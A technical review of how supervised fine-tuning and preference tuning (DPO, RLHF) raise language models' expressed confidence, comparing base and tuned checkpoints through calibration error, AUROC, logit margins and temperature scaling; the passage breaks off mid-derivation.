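# Comparing base and preference-tuned language models to find where their expressed confidence changed

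## What is being compared, and what counts as expressed confidence?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a large body of text, which gives a *base model*, and then train it further to act as an assistant, which gives a *tuned model*. The two often differ in how much confidence they express in their answers. To find where the difference arose, researchers compare either the models' outputs or the internal states that produce them. Comparing internal states is called *model diffing*. The hard part is telling whether the later training created a confidence behaviour or strengthened one that the base model already had.

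*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when asked for the capital of Saskatchewan, which is Regina, the tuned version of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, answered "Saskatoon" with a probability of 0.987. Suppose the base version also answers "Saskatoon", but with a probability of 0.40. (The base model's answer and probability are invented, though Huang and colleagues did find that base models seldom put very high probability on a wrong answer.) Both versions are wrong, so a test of accuracy would score them the same. But a user who discards every answer with a probability below 0.95 would reject the base model's error and accept the tuned model's.

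### One network at several points in its training

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix its computation, so that it gives more probability to whatever actually comes next in the training text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but switches the text to example dialogues, so the network learns to imitate an assistant's replies. Preference tuning then uses judgments of which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgments and adjust the language model until its own replies earn higher rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and works on the pairs themselves. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, it minimizes

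$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before DPO began, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the model drift further from the frozen copy. The bracket measures how far training has raised the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

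Huang and colleagues point out that this loss keeps falling as the gap widens, however wide it already is, so the formula sets no point at which training should stop. They take this as a cause of overconfidence, which is plausible but doesn't necessarily follow. The gap is between two whole replies in the training data, while confidence about Saskatchewan depends on a few tokens in answer to a question that may not appear in any pair. Only measurement can show how much the pressure to widen the gap affects that confidence.

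Each training stage starts from the previous stage's weights, and a saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with checkpoints for the base model (Meta's Llama 3.1) and for each stage after it: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right.

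This shared history permits a direct comparison. Both checkpoints have the same number of layers and the same vector sizes, so every internal state in one has a counterpart in the other. Matching sizes would not be enough without common starting weights, because two networks trained from different random starts need not use the same coordinates. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that in a simple linear network, rotating an internal representation leaves the output unchanged if the next matrix undoes the rotation. A tuned model inherits its coordinates from the base model and often moves little from them in the preference stage. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DPO left 81.4% of the weights of the eight-billion-parameter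 Tulu 3 model unchanged. The rest still amounts to well over a billion weights, spread over nearly every matrix in the network, so the figure supports comparability but is little guide to how much the behaviour changed.

Whether a signal stays in the same place after tuning has to be checked case by case. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with its tuned versions. The positions and layers that mattered for simple facts were almost the same (correlations of about 0.98 and above). The internal direction that separates true statements from false ones was also almost the same, but the direction that governs refusal of harmful requests was different.

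### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token's position it holds a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which it updates through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-8B). Attention blocks bring in information from earlier positions, but not later ones. Feedforward blocks then transform the information gathered at that position. Each block adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of these networks on this running sum, called the *residual stream*. *Activations* are the values the network computes for a given input, in the stream or inside a block, so they change from one question to the next while the weights stay fixed. Interpretability researchers use "direction" to mean a pattern across the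 numbers of an activation vector that goes with some property, such as the truth of a statement.

After the last layer the network normalizes the vector to a standard size and multiplies it by the *unembedding* matrix, which produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

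where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. The difference between two candidates is the *logit margin*, and raising $e$ to that power gives the ratio of their probabilities. Huang and colleagues report a margin of 4.35 over the runner-up at the first token of "Saskatoon", so the network made that token about 77 times as probable as its nearest rival. The invented base model, with 0.40 against 0.30, has a margin of 0.29. A rise of about four units at one position is all that separates the two.

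Because the stream is a sum, one can also split a logit into the contributions of individual blocks to find which ones widened the margin. Normalization complicates this a little. If a block lengthens the vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix ignores, normalization then shrinks all the logits together, which lowers confidence without favouring any answer.

### Answer probability, verbalized confidence and hedging

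*Answer probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of their probabilities. The product shrinks with length, so most studies take the geometric mean instead, $(\prod_t p_t)^{1/T}$ for $T$ tokens. But in "The capital is Saskatoon", the opening words have many acceptable substitutes, so their lower probabilities reduce the mean even if the model gives "Saskatoon" a probability near 1. Huang and colleagues had this problem with an SFT version of Mistral-7B, whose answers averaged ten tokens or more, compared with about three for the base model. They used the first token's probability as a measure that doesn't depend on length, though the first token of a full sentence may well be a word like "The" rather than part of the answer itself.

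Answer probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed in five tuned models and changed only the prompt before it. The answers had an average probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. This is a problem for any comparison of checkpoints, because researchers usually show a base model a few solved examples and put the tuned model's question in a chat format. Huang and colleagues removed the chat format from the tuned model's prompt as a check, but the base model's prompt still contained two solved examples, so the contexts did not quite match.

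*Verbalized confidence* is the confidence a model states when asked. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases with a range of probabilities for each, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) through "Likely" (0.6–0.7) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Hedging is a looser category that covers "I think", "possibly" and outright refusals to answer, which appear without a request for a rating and carry no number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, insist that these signals are not interchangeable and note that users normally see only the words.

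One of these can change without the others. A statement of confidence is a string of tokens with its own logits, computed after the answer is complete. Training can therefore make "Almost certain" a more probable reply without changing the logits behind "Saskatoon". It can also widen the margin for "Saskatoon" and leave an "I think" in front of it.

There is evidence that models compute verbalized confidence and answer probability differently. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered internal states in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Changing the state just after the answer shifted the verbalized confidence, while changing the state that produces the answer's first token had no such effect. The states after the answer also predicted verbalized confidence better than token probabilities alone did. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence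 Diverge in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compared the two measures in 30 base and tuned models. On single classification questions, their average correlation was only 0.135. The correlation is low partly because both scores cluster near the top of the scale in tuned models, which leaves little variation to correlate. The interventions on Gemma are therefore the better reason not to extend findings about verbalized confidence to other measures of confidence.

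### Calibration and ranking

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are right: of the answers it gives at 0.7, 70% should be correct. The usual summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

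$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, each bin holds half the answers, and the ECE is 0.10.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to trust. If the same model gave all 200 answers a confidence of 0.65, its ECE would be zero because 130 of them are right, but the right and wrong answers would have the same confidence. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting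 half. Perfect separation gives 1, and a useless score, such as the uniform 0.65, gives 0.5. The original two-bin model gets only about 0.55. Lowering its 0.9s to 0.7 would remove the calibration error completely but leave the AUROC at 0.55, because the order of the answers would stay the same.

ECE can rise after tuning with no change in confidence if the tuned model answers fewer questions correctly. A higher ECE is a reason to look for a change in confidence, but confirming one requires comparing the two checkpoints' confidence scores.

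### Four explanations for a difference

In the simplest case, *rescaling*, the tuned model's logits are the base model's multiplied by a constant. For example, if the base model gives three cities logits of 2, 1 and 0.5, a constant of three makes them 6, 3 and 1.5 in the tuned model. The leading city's probability rises from 0.63 to 0.94, and the order of the cities doesn't change. If the constant is the same for every other question, dividing the tuned logits by three (using a temperature of 3) recovers the base model's logits exactly.

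Rescaling keeps the order of candidates within a question, but it can change how questions rank by confidence. For example, suppose one question has two candidates with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48, and another has one candidate at 0.40 and sixty at 0.01 each. Doubling all the logits raises the top probability to about 0.52 for the first question and 0.96 for the second. So a change in AUROC between checkpoints does not by itself rule out rescaling.

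*Amplification* is the broader case, in which a confidence signal present in the base model becomes stronger. Unlike rescaling, it can affect some questions and not others. For example, a direction in the base model might be active whenever a question names a well-known place, and add 1 to the logit of the leading answer. After tuning, the same direction might be active on the same questions but add 3, while the outputs for questions about obscure villages stay the same. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites a documented case from outside the study of confidence, in which SFT strengthened one base model's existing representation of whether it is under evaluation.

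In *rerouting*, an existing signal becomes active on new inputs or reaches the answer by a different path. For example, a base model might have a direction for encyclopedic prose that sharpens its predictions inside reference articles. If tuning made this direction active at the start of every assistant reply, the model would answer casual questions with the certainty of an encyclopedia entry, using a signal it already had. Laubrock's own experiments showed a similar pattern for truth. Simple classifiers could use the activations of every model tested to identify whether a negated statement was true, with accuracy at or near ceiling. Several base models did not use that information in their answers, but the tuned models did.

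A *new mechanism* is a confidence signal or computation that the base model lacks. A hypothetical example is a component that detects requests for a single fact and suppresses every token that could begin a hedge, where nothing in the base model detects such requests or suppresses those tokens. This is by far the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires showing that the base model lacks something, and a signal too faint for a given method to find there will look new. The refusal direction, for example, is hard to classify. It differs between base and tuned models, which suggests something new, but Du and colleagues also found that the tuned model's direction works when inserted into the base model, so the base model evidently already had the machinery that responds to it.

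The four explanations leave open which stage of training was responsible. A preference-tuned model has usually been through SFT first, so a difference between it and the base model may come from SFT instead. Laubrock had checkpoints from each stage for two models, and in both, the change in how the model judged a text's authorship arose during SFT. SFT also changes more of the weights than preference tuning does. Mukherjee and colleagues found that it left only 6% to 15% of them unchanged. Attributing an effect to preference tuning requires comparing the checkpoints just before and just after it, which releases such as Tulu 3 make possible.

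The base model needs similar care. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models whose developers deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in a "midtraining" stage, before the base model was complete. Assistant-style text may therefore have influenced how such a base model expresses confidence, even before SFT begins.

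## How much does confidence change, and at which training stage?

On factual questions, tuned models give wrong answers with near-certainty many times as often as their base models. It is harder to tell which training stage contributes most, because researchers have measured confidence differently and started from different checkpoints.

### The earlier disagreement

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed worse calibration after post-training than before. The comparison covered post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show which stage made calibration worse.

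Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, examined the training stages of LLaMA-7B separately, measuring ECE on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, supplying the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering multiple-choice questions. SFT generally raised ECE, and more passes through the data raised it further, while accuracy stayed roughly level. ECE rose more with Alpaca, a set of replies generated by a GPT model, than with OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model made no significant difference to ECE.

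This last finding may be due more to the training method than to RLHF. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They had found that LoRA nearly eliminates the damage during SFT, so it may have protected the model during RLHF too.

Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared base and tuned versions of open models from six families and found that the effect of tuning on calibration depended on how they measured it. When they used expected calibration error (ECE), tuning improved calibration in some cases, such as Llama-3-8B on humanities questions. Most of these improvements disappeared when they switched to static calibration error, which uses the probabilities of all the answer options instead of only the chosen one. A few came back when they scored each option by its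 least likely token. Calibration got worse for every model on every task only when they combined static calibration error with the probability of the option's letter (A, B, C or D).

Oh and Hwang regard this last combination as the strictest, since letters share no wording that could blur the options together. But it also depends heavily on how well the model handles the format. They gave no solved examples, and a base model that hasn't learned to reply with a letter may spread its probability for that reason alone. Their more informative result is that the models ranked in nearly the same order on every task, with OLMo-7B changing most and Qwen2-72B least, which suggests that the size of the change depends on the training recipe as well as the test.

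### Near-certain errors in five pairs of models

Huang and colleagues asked five pairs of base and tuned models 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which asks about entities of varying fame, and 9,758 from the quiz collection TriviaQA. The models always generated the most probable next token, and confidence was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. A *confident error* is a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

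| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Confident errors, base → tuned | Increase | ECE, base → tuned | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 14.1× | 0.097 → 0.378 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 35.4× | 0.042 → 0.400 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 15.7× | 0.018 → 0.262 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
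| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 10.0× | 0.017 → 0.264 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 19.8× | 0.066 → 0.371 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models, partly because they gave far more confident answers overall, including correct ones. The share of confident answers that were wrong also rose, by a factor of about three to ten. A calibrated model would get at most 5% of such answers wrong, a standard that all five base models met and none of the tuned models did.

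Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 98.6% were plainly false. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7, the tuned models repeated the same wrong answer about 68% of the time. Agreement between samples was therefore almost useless for detecting errors among confident answers, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. Answer probability did better, at 0.661 and 0.723, so even in this narrow band near certainty, right answers tended to have slightly higher probabilities than wrong ones.

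The ECE figures reflect changes in both confidence and accuracy, since accuracy fell in every pair. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the tuned Llama-3.1-8B had an average confidence of about 0.72, against roughly 0.55 for the base model. Lower accuracy accounts for about 0.10 of the final 0.262 gap between confidence and accuracy, and higher confidence accounts for the rest.

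That calculation depends on the accuracy figures, which conflict. Huang and colleagues report in a breakdown by dataset that tuning *raised* Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA. If so, the increase in confidence must account for the whole rise in ECE. The error counts vary too. Qwen3-8B's count rises from 50 to 1,768 in the main comparison, a 35-fold increase, but from 92 to 924 in the breakdown, a 10-fold increase. The base models make so few of these errors that small differences in procedure change the multiple a lot. The direction of the change is the same everywhere, but the exact multiples deserve little weight.

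### How much of the increase comes from the prompt

Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models a bare prompt, with just the question and a cue to answer, to test whether the confidence came from the chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. The last column is again calculated from their counts.

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare prompt | Increase with bare prompt | Extra errors that remained |
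|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 13.7× | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 6.0× | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 4.1× | 34% |

Without the chat format, the tuned models still made confident errors 4.1 to 13.7 times as often as their base models. (The introduction to Huang and colleagues' paper gives the range as 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral.) Removing the chat format eliminated 85% of the extra errors in Llama-3-8B and about two thirds in Qwen3-8B. These counts don't support the paper's conclusion that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence.

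Training may still be responsible for those errors, since the chat markers may have their effect only because the model learned during training what kind of text follows them. Separating the effects of the prompt and training would require running the base model with the chat format as well, which this experiment did not do. The bare prompt also lacked the base model's two solved examples and its instruction to reply with only the name of the entity. Omitting that instruction could lengthen the answers and change their average probability.

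### Following one model through its training

Huang and colleagues also ran all 22,267 questions on each Tulu 3 checkpoint, beginning with the base model, Llama-3.1-8B. *Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token has all the probability.

| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong | Entropy at first token | Logit margin at first token |
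|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4.1% | 3.625 | 1.256 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8.0% | 2.818 | 1.465 |
| After DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.150 | 1.776 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 852 | 13.5% | 1.936 | 2.024 |

Every stage made the model more confident. Entropy fell from 3.625, equivalent to choosing among about 38 equally likely tokens, to 1.936, equivalent to about seven. Which stage had the largest effect depends on the measure. SFT reduced entropy the most and multiplied the number of confident errors by 4.1, compared with 2.4 for DPO and 1.4 for the last stage. DPO added the most confident errors (363, against 195 for SFT and 231 for the last stage) and widened the margin between the top two candidates the most.

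The steps after SFT are easier to interpret than the step from the base model to SFT, because any effect of moving from solved examples to a chat format would occur in that first step, as would most of the change in answer length. Wrong answers averaged 2.6 tokens in the base model and 3.2 to 3.5 afterwards. Even this small increase can raise measured confidence, because once a model has begun a name, the remaining tokens are often nearly certain. If the first token has probability $p$ and the others are close to 1, the geometric mean over $T$ tokens is about $p^{1/T}$. An answer of 2.6 tokens then needs a first-token probability of 0.88 to reach 0.95 overall, while one of 3.5 tokens needs only 0.84. Some answers could therefore have crossed the 0.95 threshold after SFT just by being longer.

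In a second series, which starts from Mistral-7B, length has the opposite effect. Confident errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The count fell to 13 because the SFT model answers in full sentences, which lowers the geometric mean. At a lower threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341. The first token isn't a clean alternative when replies are this long (wrong answers after DPO averaged 41 tokens). Tulu 3 is the better evidence, though it is only one training run.

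### When further training improves calibration

Two controlled comparisons find that the same kind of training can help or harm. Both start from a finished assistant, so they measure the effect of *additional* training and cannot show how the assistant came to differ from its base model.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data, one with SFT, one with DPO and one with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each reply against others to the same prompt. For questions with fixed options, confidence was the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of all the options. For open questions, the model judged its own answer, and confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

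| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but calibration error (ECE) fell under both. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy. That fits the GRPO results, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. Under DPO, accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6, so average confidence probably fell too. DPO did worsen the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, mostly on one of the seven tasks, school mathematics, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629.

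SFT improved calibration in Xie and colleagues' experiments, but it made LLaMA-7B and Tulu 3 overconfident. The training data probably explain the difference. SFT trains a model to match the frequencies in its examples, and Xie and colleagues trained on the same seven tasks they tested, including examples of the model judging its own answers. A model that sees how often "Yes" is correct on a task can learn that rate. General dialogues don't show a model how often its answers about obscure facts are correct. So the training stage alone doesn't predict whether a model will become overconfident.

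When confidence is measured also matters. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering math problems. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they compared SFT on a stronger model's solutions, reinforcement learning, and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a stronger model supplies a target for each token. Their confidence score increased as the model concentrated its probability on fewer tokens.

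Before the reasoning began, the reinforcement-learning model's confidence was worse than chance at predicting which problems the model would solve (AUROC 0.320), so confidence tended to be higher on the problems it went on to fail. The AUROC was 0.594 for the starting model and 0.644 for the distilled one. After the reasoning was complete, the order reversed. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the most confident tenth and took the most common answer among them. This raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%.

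The early score comes from the first token of the reasoning, which probably begins a stock phrase. Reinforcement learning may have made that phrase routine without changing any estimate of difficulty. Either way, a single figure for "the model's confidence" would hide the reversal.

### Reward models prefer confident replies

One proposed cause is the reward models used in RLHF. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a reply and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, even when human judges had rejected the reply.

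Whether this preference makes a trained model overconfident is a separate question. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, and asked it to rate its confidence after answering directly. ECE was lower than at the SFT checkpoint on four of six datasets, but on all four, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell. On CommonsenseQA, for example, accuracy rose by 4.6 points and ECE fell by 3.5. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence must have risen by about one point, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose more.

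Leng and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an intervention in which they retrained the reward model to score high confidence well on good replies and low confidence well on bad ones. They then ran PPO once with the original reward model and once with the retrained one. Both runs used the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. The model tuned with the retrained reward model had a lower ECE on all six datasets (0.121 against 0.222 on CommonsenseQA). Only the reward model differed between the runs, so how it scores confidence does affect the confidence the tuned model states.

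This explanation covers verbalized confidence, which can rise without any change in answer probability.

### From the DPO loss to the probability of an answer

For answer probability, Huang and colleagues blame the form of the DPO loss. Write $\Delta$ for the *preference margin*, which is how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to that of the rejected one. It is the bracket in the DPO loss divided by $\beta$, so the loss on one pair is $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which equals $\ln(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$. Its derivative is

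$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\frac{e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Because $\sigma$ is positive at every finite value, the derivative is always negative, which is why the loss has no built-in stopping point.

The pressure to widen the margin fades quickly. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in these experiments, its size is 0.05 at a margin of 0, 0.012 at 20 and 0.0007 at 50. It continues indefinitely only if the judgments never conflict. If a fraction $q$ of judges prefer the first reply and the rest prefer the second, the average loss is lowest at the finite margin where $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = q$. SFT also has no stopping point when a prompt always has the same target, because the derivative of $-\ln p$ with respect to the target token's logit is $-(1-p)$, which never reaches zero.

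Huang and colleagues conclude that the logit margin at the first answer token must also grow without limit, but this doesn't follow.

- The preference margin sums over every token in both replies. If both begin "The capital is Saskatoon" and differ only later, the shared opening cancels exactly, and the pair exerts no direct pressure on "Saskatoon".
- Training can also widen the preference margin by making the rejected reply less probable, without making the preferred one more so.
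- The logit margin compares the model's top two candidates, which need not be the tokens in the pair. If the preferred reply begins with the model's second choice, training first *narrows* the logit margin.
- The test questions were almost entirely absent from the training pairs (the overlap check found one). Any effect on them must come through weights that many questions share, and the derivation does not describe how that happens.

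The proof also assumes that the model starts out assigning almost equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. For Llama-3.1-8B, that would mean an entropy of about 11.8 at the first token, but Huang and colleagues measured 3.6.

Tests of the link between the two margins give it partial support. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with one pass of DPO at different values of $\beta$, where a lower value lets the model drift further from its starting point. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.05 raised the average first-token logit margin from 3.79 to 4.07 and the number of confident errors from 1,595 to 1,701, as the explanation predicts. But the two measures moved in opposite directions when the training data changed. Preference pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset produced a smaller logit margin than pairs from UltraFeedback (3.67 against 3.90), yet more confident errors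 (1,718 against 1,630). In Qwen3-8B, DPO did not cause runaway growth in the logit margin.

### Limiting the preference margin

If unlimited pressure causes overconfidence, a limit should reduce it. Huang and colleagues tried this by replacing $\beta\Delta$ in the loss with the smaller of $\beta\Delta$ and a ceiling:

$$M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H}{\ln|V|}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the frozen model's entropy at the first token, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $M_0$ and $\gamma$ are constants (3.8 and 1 in the main version). Once a pair reaches the ceiling, its derivative is zero, so it stops affecting the weights. The ceiling is lower for prompts where the frozen model was unsure.

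They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 preference pairs for ten passes, with and without the limit.

| | Standard DPO, pass 1 | Standard DPO, pass 10 | With limit, pass 1 | With limit, pass 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 1,630 | 2,137 | 1,591 | 1,480 |
| Logit margin at first token | 3.61 | 4.51 | 3.60 | 3.77 |
| Accuracy | 47.6% | 42.9% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| ECE | 0.282 | 0.410 | 0.279 | 0.363 |

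The largest difference came at the eighth pass, when standard DPO made 2,409 confident errors and the limited version made 1,559, or 35% fewer. This is good evidence that continuing to train for a larger preference margin can produce confident errors, because the two runs differed only in the loss and the logit margin changed as intended.

The experiment explains much less of the original difference between base and tuned models. The starting checkpoint was already a tuned model with 1,615 confident errors, and ten passes with the limit eliminated only 135 of them. After a single pass, the runs with and without the limit differed by 39 errors, or 2.4%. A small difference is expected from the derivative, because at a ceiling of 3.8 the pressure has already fallen to about 4% of its initial strength. Cutting it off therefore matters mainly when training repeats the same pairs many times.

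ECE is also a problem for the explanation because it rose from 0.279 to 0.363 even with the limit, while accuracy stayed at 47.6% and the first-token logit margin barely moved. Since accuracy was constant, the increase must come from a change in confidence, which the margin does not account for. Later tokens may have become more certain, or confidence may have changed on particular questions without moving the average margin much.

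### What a fairer comparison would still leave open

These studies could remove most of their confounding factors by running both checkpoints with both prompt formats, which gives four combinations instead of two or three, and by scoring the same answers in each checkpoint. For example, they could compare the probabilities of "Regina" and "Saskatoon" after an identical prompt, so that neither length nor a change of answer could affect the result. They would then measure accuracy separately.

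Even doing this for every checkpoint would show only at which training stage the confidence changed, not where in the network. Suppose that after the same prompt, the probability of "Saskatoon" rises from 0.40 in the base model to 0.99 after DPO. Rescaling, another form of amplification, rerouting or a new mechanism could each produce that rise, and each would add the same amount to the ECE. Huang and colleagues looked inside the network and found that the logit margin widens in the last few layers, but this also happens in their base models when those models are confident.

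Outputs are most useful for testing rescaling, because it makes an exact prediction: one temperature should recover the base model's probabilities on every question.

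## Is the tuned model only a sharper version of the base model?

Tuning does more than multiply the base model's logits by a constant, because the base and tuned models often give different answers, and such a multiplication can't cause that. It is harder to rule out that most of the added confidence comes from a shared scaling of the logits. Several calibration methods seem to support this idea, but most of their results are only indirect evidence for it.

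### What a temperature can undo

With a temperature $\tau$, the softmax formula becomes

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and flattens the probabilities. Suppose a base model gives Saskatoon, Regina and Moose Jaw logits of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows two invented tuned models, one that doubles these logits and one that also swaps the logits for Saskatoon and Regina.

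| Logits | Temperature | Saskatoon | Regina | Moose Jaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Doubled: 4, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Doubled: 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Doubled and swapped: 2, 4, 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Doubled and swapped: 2, 4, 0 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Doubled and swapped: 2, 4, 0 | 8.5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Sampling the first tuned model at a temperature of 2 restores the base model's probabilities exactly. No temperature does so for the second tuned model, because Regina stays ahead at every temperature.

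In practice, tuning often changes how a model ranks the possible answers. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned models from several families on multiple-choice questions. In the median pair, the two models chose different answers on 28.9% of questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance-exam questions, and on 46.7% of the word problems in MathQA. If tuning only rescaled the base model's scores, both figures would be zero.

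Some of these disagreements may occur where the top answers have nearly equal logits. Few models can solve a MathQA problem without writing out any working, so both versions may be close to guessing, and a slight change in the logits is then enough to reverse their order. The rates are therefore compatible with tuning that multiplies all the logits by the same large factor and makes small changes to individual ones.

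### Fitting the temperature to the base model

Engineers usually choose a temperature with the help of labelled answers, picking the value that gives the right answers the highest probability overall. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, used the base model in place of labels. The simplest way to do this is to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned probabilities are from the base probabilities $p_i$:

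$$D(\tau) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i(\tau)}$$

Here $q_i(\tau)$ is the tuned model's probability for option $i$ at temperature $\tau$. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

Questions on which the models disagree distort this fit in two ways. First, the base model's confidence is in a different answer from the tuned model's. Suppose a perfectly calibrated base model gets 50% of its answers right and the tuned model gets 60%. Matching the tuned model's average confidence to the base model's sets it at 0.50, ten points below the tuned model's accuracy.

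The other is that disagreements push the temperature up. Writing $\beta$ for $1/\tau$, the slope of the divergence is

$$\frac{dD}{d\beta} = \sum_i q_i z_i - \sum_i p_i z_i$$

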